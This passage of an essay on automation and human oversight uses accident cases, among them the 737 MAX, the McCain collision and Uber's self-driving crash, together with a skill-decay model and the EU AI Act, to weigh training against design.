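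After surveying the fleet, the Navy decided to go back to physical throttles. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis called the touchscreen system overly complex and said throttles were "probably the number-one feedback" from the survey (USNI News, *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls*, 2019). A survey shows which controls sailors prefer, not which cause fewer errors, but this preference makes sense because someone holding two levers can see and feel that one is further forward.

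Physical throttles alone might not have prevented the McCain's collision. They address the mismatched propeller thrust that made the ship turn faster, but the helmsman would still have lost control of the steering. A slower turn would have given the crew more time to find where steering control had gone, though nobody has established how much more.

The change also took years. The Navy planned the first installation for the summer of 2020. In May 2023, sailors from the destroyer USS Fitzgerald were still practising on the new controls in a Philadelphia laboratory because their ship would not get them until 2024, according to DVIDS's *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*. Until their ships were refitted, crews with the old controls had to rely on training and procedures. In 2018 the Navy began requiring captains to certify that their crews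 could transfer control correctly. Orlady's argument that crews have to operate whatever equipment they have applies to these ships. Even the better design required training, as the sailors in Philadelphia showed.

### The same errors for thirty years

For each of the three accidents, at least one change to the equipment would probably have prevented it. Training would probably have prevented the McCain accident and might well have prevented the Air France one, but its effect is hardest to judge for the Royal Majesty. The McCain's crew lacked a simple piece of knowledge, whereas the Royal Majesty's officers mostly failed to use knowledge they had. Whether a crew lacks knowledge or fails to use it is a better guide to whether training would help than the quality of the equipment, which was poor on both ships.

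Three cases are too few to show which pattern is more common. The NTSB's report on the Royal Majesty quotes a paper by Rothblum and colleagues, which gives figures from an earlier study of 100 marine accidents. Inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35 per cent of them, and poor human-factors design to about a third. These figures suggest that the two problems are about equally common, but they do not show how often both occurred in the same accident. Most of the accidents involving either problem may have had one obvious remedy, or most may have involved both problems, as the McCain collision did.

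Strauch (2017), in *The Automation-by-Expertise-by-Training Interaction*, argues that poor design and inadequate training are connected. He reviewed accident reports, studies by regulators and research on training, and found that operators made identical errors with automation in accidents 30 years apart. In his account, designers give automated systems more functions than operators need and interfaces that can make it harder to follow what the system is doing. Operators then need more expertise, but training programmes lack the time and money to provide all of it. Operators have to learn the rest on the job, and many never do.

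If Strauch is right, how much training can achieve depends on how complicated the equipment is. A week's course might be enough for a simple console but too short for one with hundreds of functions. His argument leaves open the possibility that training can work, because the limits he describes are of time and resources, which an employer could remove by paying for more training. An employer could also reduce the need for training by buying simpler equipment. Strauch recommends planning the automation and the training together.

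Training can also cover the wrong skills. In *Human Factors in Automation Design*, Lee and Seppelt cite an analysis of the US Coast Guard's certification exam for radar operators. Three quarters of the questions tested skills that the equipment had taken over, and too few tested the skills that operators now needed more, such as interpreting the movements of many ships at once. Lee and Seppelt add that automation often leaves people with mental tasks that look easy, so organisations train them less.

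The same errors kept recurring, but air traffic grew several times over during those 30 years, so an error could have become much rarer per flight and still caused an accident every few years. Strauch's review shows that neither training nor design has eliminated these errors, but to measure whether they have become less likely, we would need to count the flights on which nothing went wrong.

### What accident reports leave out

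Investigators rarely see the failures that crews catch. If every missed failure ended in an accident, and better training raised the share that crews catch from 90 to 99 per cent, then 1,000 failures would cause 10 accidents instead of 100. All 10 reports would still describe a trained crew that missed the problem, so someone who read only the reports might conclude that training was useless. Likewise, a good display would appear in the reports only when it had failed to help. The 13 earlier Airbus flights are valuable because they include some of the successes that accident reports leave out.

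Hindsight distorts the reports too. The red lights seem important to anyone who knows the Royal Majesty was heading for Nantucket. But the second officer had a map that showed him on course and a system that had been reliable for years. He should still have checked, but the clues were less obvious to him than they are when listed in a report. Hindsight also makes remedies look better than they are. Most accidents require several things to go wrong, so removing almost any one of them would have prevented that accident. An external alarm on the receiver would have saved the Royal Majesty, but a habit of cross-checking protects against both a receiver failure and a wrongly plotted course, which the alarm wouldn't detect.

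Investigators can also disagree about the main cause. The Navy's report attributed the McCain collision primarily to "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance", as USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017) records. The NTSB studied the same three minutes and named the Navy's lack of oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. Counts of the causes named in accident reports therefore partly reflect what investigators tend to look for.

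### Crews who saved a failing aircraft

The best-known success is US Airways Flight 1549. In January 2009 an Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese shortly after taking off from New York and lost nearly all power in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the plane on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived.

The crew had not practised this emergency in a simulator, and they could complete only part of the checklist. Its writers had assumed that both engines would fail at cruising altitude, where pilots have much more time. Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine, long before that step came up in the checklist, which kept electricity flowing to the flight controls. His experience made up for a badly designed procedure, which is good evidence that people can do more than add errors to a system.

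The aircraft's design also helped him. Its flight computers limited how far he could raise the nose, which protected the aircraft from a stall as he slowed down over the water. The Air France A330 had similar protection, but lost it when the probes froze and the flight controls switched to a more basic mode, which AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) calls "alternate law". The aircraft on the Hudson also carried slides that doubled as life rafts, although the rules did not require them for that flight.

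Skill can also save lives in an emergency that training cannot reliably prepare crews for. In 1989 an engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa and destroyed all three hydraulic systems, which left the pilots without normal flight controls. They steered by varying the power of the other two engines and reached the runway at Sioux City. The aircraft broke up on landing, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived. Investigators later had other skilled pilots try the same thing in a simulator, and concluded from those trials that a safe landing depended too much on chance for anyone to teach it. The manufacturer added a valve to keep some hydraulic fluid in the system after similar damage.

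### Collisions with the ground before and after warning systems

Accident rates avoid some of the problems with individual reports because they also count the flights that ended safely. The most useful example is controlled flight into terrain, in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground or water without realising how close it is. Avoiding the ground has always been a basic part of pilot training, yet these crashes were once among the main causes of death in airline accidents.

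Engineers then developed the ground-proximity warning system, which measures the height above the ground and warns the pilots to pull up if the aircraft is getting too close too fast. The FAA required it on large American airliners after a TWA flight hit a mountain in Virginia in December 1974. Large passenger aircraft had about 3.5 fatal crashes of this kind a year before the system was developed and about two a year in the mid-1970s. Air traffic was growing, so the risk per flight fell further than these numbers show. Pilot training did not suddenly get much better in those years, so the warning system plausibly explains much of the improvement.

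But other things changed too. After the Virginia crash, the FAA clarified what pilots should do when a controller clears them for an approach, which had confused the TWA crew. Air traffic control computers began to alert controllers to aircraft that were too low. In the 1980s airlines began to teach crews to question each other's decisions, which should also have reduced these crashes. Some of the fall may also have happened too early to be a result of the American requirement.

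Training also makes it hard to tell how much a later improvement to the ground proximity warning system helped. The original system sensed only the ground directly below, so it could give very little warning of a steep mountain. From 1996 an enhanced version compared the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain ahead. Collisions with terrain became much rarer, but the Flight Safety Foundation had been running an international training and education campaign on the same danger since earlier in the decade. A fairer test would compare aircraft with and without the enhanced system in the same years and regions, with crews who had the same training. Even that would be difficult, because airlines that buy safety equipment early probably train their pilots better too.

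The comparison also does not fully separate design from training, because a warning works only if the pilots respond. In 2012 the captain of a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia switched off the terrain warning because he thought its map was wrong, and the aircraft hit a mountain, killing all 45 people on board. In 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded to the warning by applying full power and pulling up, as they had learned to do. But they had forgotten that the speed brakes, panels on the wings that slow the aircraft, were still extended, and the 757 hit a mountain near its summit. American investigators then asked the FAA to study speed brakes that retract automatically when pilots apply high power.

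## Audits and inquiries: how organisations override preparation

Accident investigators usually begin with the people at the controls, but auditors and committees of inquiry can examine the managers and officials who decided years earlier how much preparation those people would get. Few cases are as well documented as that of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

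### A safety assessment that relied on quick pilots

The MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was high. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS read only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS pushed again five seconds later if the false reading continued. To stop it permanently, they had to cut off the stabiliser's motor with two other switches and then adjust the stabiliser by hand.

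Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the company rated this hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic". It assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would easily recognise the movement, counter it at once and follow the memorised emergency procedure. The rating determined how much protection the equipment needed, and it was too low to require a second sensor, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

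Boeing had evidence against the assumption. In 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that it told the FAA, airlines or pilots, and no rule required it to do so.

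One slow response doesn't show how long a typical pilot would take. But an airline crew on an ordinary flight would probably be slower than a test pilot in a simulator, so the result was at least a good reason to test more pilots.

Boeing's engineers also noticed the weak points in MCAS. In December 2015 one asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in June 2016, after a test flight, another asked whether its repeated activation was a safety issue. Boeing later told the committee that its experts had seen no need for a redesign, because crews could manage the problem with well-understood techniques and procedures. The company treated pilots' existing training as a reason not to fix the defect.

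### Several alerts at once

The simulator tests behind the hazard rating left out much of what the crews would face. The testers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and noticed the nose dropping. Nobody simulated the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the same false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which problem to deal with first.

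The NTSB compared three flights on which this happened, based on preliminary accident reports.

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the crash | Countered MCAS several times, cut off the stabiliser's motor and worked through three checklists | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes, but not fully at the end | 189 people died |
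| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Apparently cut off the motor after the second activation, but it was running again shortly before the crash | 157 people died |

Both crews flew the same aircraft with the same fault, and nobody had told either crew that MCAS existed. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit reportedly helped the first crew. That crew's success shows that people could cope with the defect, but an airline cannot count on having a third pilot on board.

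The Ethiopian crew should have been better informed than the Lion Air crew, because the FAA had ordered a change to the flight manual nine days after the first crash. The new text described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to cut off the stabiliser motor and leave it off. The crew did discuss the cutoff switches, but by then the stabiliser was so far out of position that they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, they briefly used the electric controls again, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The written instructions did not prevent the crash, and it remains unclear what difference simulator practice would have made.

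The NTSB's report cannot settle that question. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt stressed that the report does not analyse the pilots' actions. He described a gap between the assumptions behind the aircraft's approval and the experience of crews who faced many alarms at once.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said that manufacturers that count on pilots to respond quickly and correctly to a failure should consider every alert that might accompany it, and that the FAA should develop proper methods for checking such assumptions. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. The NTSB also wanted aircraft to show pilots which action is most urgent when several alerts appear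 together. If an assumption proves wrong, the NTSB would let manufacturers respond with better design, procedures or training, but it did not rank these options as the military's order of precedence does.

Boeing's manual made the pilots' preparation worse in one respect. The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error had disabled the alert on more than 80 per cent of the aircraft. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. A year after discovering it, Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. Boeing and the FAA did not consider the alert critical to safety, and it might not have led the pilots to the right procedure. But a pilot who had studied the manual carefully would have taken the absence of the alert as a sign that the sensors agreed.

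### Selling an aircraft that needed no simulator training

Boeing relied on trained pilots to make MCAS safe, but it also tried to keep their training for the new aircraft as short as possible. It aimed for Level B training, which takes place on a computer or in a classroom, without a simulator. The MAX's chief project engineer told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that this was a "design objective". The FAA approved Level B training in August 2016, and pilots who already flew the previous 737 could complete the course in about two hours.

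Boeing had a financial reason to avoid a simulator requirement for the MAX. In 2011 it had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the old and new models interchangeably. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on another 191, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Airlines also had reasons to avoid simulators. In early 2020 American Airlines had one MAX simulator for 4,200 pilots. If two pilots shared each three-hour session, training them all would have taken almost nine months with the simulator running day and night.

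This aim affected what Boeing told people about MCAS. According to a summary of a 2013 meeting, presenting it as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact", and Boeing decided to describe it as part of an existing system. In 2015 the FAA group responsible for pilot training listed six MAX systems that might require more training, and thought some would need a simulator. MCAS was not on the list. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful the following year, and the group did not learn of the change until after the Lion Air crash.

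The aim also restricted the design. The committee reports that Boeing left out a synthetic airspeed indicator, a backup that estimates speed from other data, partly because it might have required simulator training. In most of the cases covered so far, an organisation chose training because changing the equipment was harder, whereas Boeing gave up a possible improvement to the equipment to avoid extra training.

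Some Boeing staff knew that they were assuming skills pilots might no longer have. In 2014 Mark Forkner, a technical pilot who handled training requirements, proposed describing a way of trimming the aircraft as a very intuitive basic skill. A colleague feared that it was no longer intuitive to younger pilots and those who relied too much on automation. Forkner replied that this was probably true, but "it's the box we're painted into with the Level B training requirements". Bainbridge had predicted this kind of skill loss three decades earlier.

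After the FAA's decision, Forkner persuaded at least one foreign airline to drop its plan for simulator sessions. He told a colleague in 2017 that Boeing "will not allow" any regulator to require them. That June he complained in a message that Lion Air might need a simulator to fly the MAX.

Two former heads of the MAX programme defended the policy on safety grounds. They argued that the old and new models should look and handle alike because a pilot may fly one in the morning and the other in the afternoon. This is a serious argument, since ICAO had warned about pilots who carry habits from one aircraft to another. But it is a reason to make the aircraft behave alike, including when a sensor fails, and not a reason to keep pilots ignorant of a system that can make the new model behave differently.

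Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Boeing's critics may find its account of the company's motives more convincing than others do. The report's main facts come from Boeing documents and from interviews with Boeing managers, so they depend much less on who wrote it.

### What changed before the aircraft flew again

In January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again that November, after requiring changes to the software and the training. MCAS now compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can no longer move the stabiliser so far that pilots cannot hold the nose up with the column alone. The FAA also required revised checklists and a working alert for disagreement between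 the sensors. In the required simulator training, pilots see MCAS activate and practise dealing with a runaway stabiliser.

The software changes alone would probably have prevented both crashes. The sensors differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 on the Ethiopian one, so the new MCAS would not have activated on either. The effect of training alone is less certain. A Lion Air crew that had met the same combination of alerts in a simulator might well have cut off the motor in time, as the crew on the previous flight did. The Ethiopian crew knew about the cutoff switches but would have needed practice in using them before the aircraft was badly out of trim.

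Captain Sullenberger, who had landed on the Hudson, supported both remedies in his testimony to the committee. He wanted pilots to first meet such emergencies in a simulator, and manufacturers to stop designing aircraft with traps that pilots must overcome. Because the FAA introduced the two remedies together, the MAX's later safety record cannot show how much each contributed.

### A test driver left alone

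On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had trained the operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over when necessary, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency.

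Uber originally put two operators in each car but removed the second several months before the crash, which left one person to watch a system that mostly worked. Cameras inside the cars recorded the operators, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator had made the weak oversight more harmful.

The operator already knew she had to watch the road, but a colleague in the next seat, or a manager who checked the recordings, would have made it much harder for her to use a phone for long. A second operator might still not have noticed Herzberg any sooner. In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students followed an aid's errors about as often as students working alone. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and began to monitor their attention.

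### Similar automation under different rules

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the US Army used Patriot and the US Navy used Aegis, two air-defence systems with very similar automation. Both systems can detect an aircraft or missile, decide whether it is hostile and fire at it without a human command, although an operator can stop them.

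The Army encouraged its Patriot crews to trust the system. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said that training relied on rote drills instead of exercising judgment. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, so it fired only after an operator had confirmed the wrong identification. These operators had the authority to refuse, but their training had taught them to react quickly and believe the system.

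The Navy gave people a larger part in identifying aircraft. Several qualified sailors help identify each one, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and a 1991 training manual warns them that some of the equipment is prone to failure.

In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships and had been warned of an attack, reported a descending military aircraft. Kahn and colleagues conclude that good organisational measures can reduce automation bias, but that accidents remain possible, especially under stress.

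The comparison shows that operators of similar equipment can make opposite mistakes. Patriot's operators accepted wrong information from the machine, while the Vincennes's crew failed to use correct information. The comparison does not show which policy was safer, because Kahn and colleagues do not count how often each system identified aircraft correctly. The Navy's manual also dates from three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it may reflect a lesson from that disaster more than the crew's training.

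### Practice that nobody counts

Organisations can also weaken preparation unintentionally. The FAA had encouraged more manual flying, but according to Gan and Gan's summary of a 2016 Department of Transportation audit, the FAA could not readily tell how often pilots flew manually.

The audit shows only that the FAA could not have known whether pilots had lost their skill, or whether its advice had changed anything. Flight recorders register when the autopilot is on, so an airline can fairly easily measure how much manual flying its pilots do. It could then compare those records with results from unannounced manual exercises in a simulator to see whether pilots were practising enough.

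Airline staff describe similar neglect in NASA's *Training for Emergencies*, a collection of anonymous comments from a symposium. One wrote that "we certify our pilots, not train them". At that airline, trainers often checked two captains together and had to rush through the exercises. The writer believed that crews then rushed on real flights too, and blamed a training department that wanted to turn out 20 to 40 new pilots a month with as little money and time as possible. At another airline, each class of new pilots gave the next a book listing what every examiner asked, so pilots could pass the check without having to recognise an unfamiliar emergency.

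These comments come from people who chose to complain, so they don't show how common such practices are. Other participants disagreed about the value of training. One thought the symposium was unfairly treating training as the solution to a problem nobody had fully identified. Another had survived a complex emergency with no time to open a checklist, and credited years of experience and thorough training in how the aircraft's systems worked.

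### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

This neglect may have causes other than greed or carelessness. In a September 2026 paper, Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to argue that even a careful organisation has a reason to let skill fade when its automation improves.

In the model, staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes breaks down. Their skill fades unless the organisation pays for practice and training. The organisation decides how much to spend by weighing that cost against the harm from missed errors. It knows that skill fades and that the checker can fail, and it bears the full cost of any harm.

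The model uses the sensitivity measure d′ from signal detection theory. The squares of the separate contributions add up:

d′² = baseline + human skill + checker

The baseline of 0.25 represents what people can detect without special training. If staff may wrongly reject 5 per cent of good work, they detect a share Φ(d′ − 1.645) of the errors. With the best checker in the illustration, which contributes 16, the organisation maintains human skill of only 0.48. The resulting d′ is about 4.09, and 99.3 per cent of errors are detected. If the checker fails, its contribution falls to zero, d′ drops to about 0.85, and staff detect 21.5 per cent of errors.

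The organisation maintains so little skill because more would hardly help while the checker works. By the same formula, raising skill from 0.48 to 1.48 would improve detection by about 0.2 percentage points with the best checker and by about 10 points with the weakest, which contributes 2.25. Practice costs the same in both cases, so the organisation with the better checker provides less of it.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | After ten periods of failure |
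|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model with invented settings, and no organisation has measured them. Over a long history that includes the failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors and the one with the weakest misses 15.0 per cent, so the figures do not imply that an employer should choose a weak checker. The danger is concentrated at the start of a failure, which matters most where a few missed errors could be disastrous.

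An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30 per cent of the harm would detect only 23 per cent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50 per cent if it bore all of the harm. Many companies may be closer to the first case, since customers and bystanders often suffer most of the damage.

Hiring or retraining people after the checker fails takes time, so Gan and Gan also calculate how much skill an organisation must hold in advance. Suppose it needs a skill level of 1, loses 10 per cent of its skill each period, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure begins. If it starts at exactly 1, it falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 over the next three periods. To still be at 1 in the third period, it must start at 1/0.9³ = 1.372, a reserve of about 37 per cent above the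 minimum. A smaller reserve is enough if staff regain skill by doing the checker's work during the failure, or if some training is already under way.

The model may be too optimistic about the first hours of a failure. It assumes that everyone knows the checker has stopped working, whereas participants in the laboratory experiments often missed the first failure. It also treats poor performance as a loss of skill, but a larger reserve of skill would not help people who had only become less attentive, as the Polish endoscopists may have. Gan and Gan suggest regularly testing staff without the checker, using planted errors, to measure how much they can still detect.

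In the model, organisations could also improve detection without training. When the best checker fails, letting staff reject 20 per cent of good work instead of 5 per cent would immediately raise detection from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent. A hospital or software company could plan to delay more decisions while its checker is down.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as some medical devices and software that ranks job applicants. It divides responsibility for that oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

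Article 14 requires providers to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 4, which covers AI more broadly, requires providers and deployers to take measures to give their staff sufficient "AI literacy", suited to their background and to how they use the system.

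The literacy duty took effect in February 2025. The Act originally set most duties for high-risk AI to start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to start in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. It also proposed removing the literacy duty from companies and instead requiring governments and the Commission to encourage literacy. Employers therefore need the current consolidated text, not the 2024 version, to know which duties apply.

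The Act requires more than training. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then to control the risks that remain, and to provide information and, where appropriate, training. This is close to the order of precedence in the military standard. Article 26 also requires that overseers have authority, which matters because a trained overseer who is not allowed to stop the system can do little.

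The Act's duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias offers less protection than it appears to, because explaining the bias to Skitka's students did not detectably reduce their omission errors. A provider could put a warning on the screen or display the evidence against each recommendation. The evidence would give overseers more information for judging the recommendation, but the Act does not specify which measure is enough.

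Gan and Gan also point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could manage if part of the system failed. A deployer could train its staff thoroughly in the first year and then let them lose most of what they had learned.

The Act also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Pilots of the original 737 MAX could override MCAS and switch it off, and Boeing assumed they would do both in time. To avoid the same mistake, a regulator could ask providers to test ordinary users with realistic, unannounced failures, and ask deployers to repeat the test after months of routine work.
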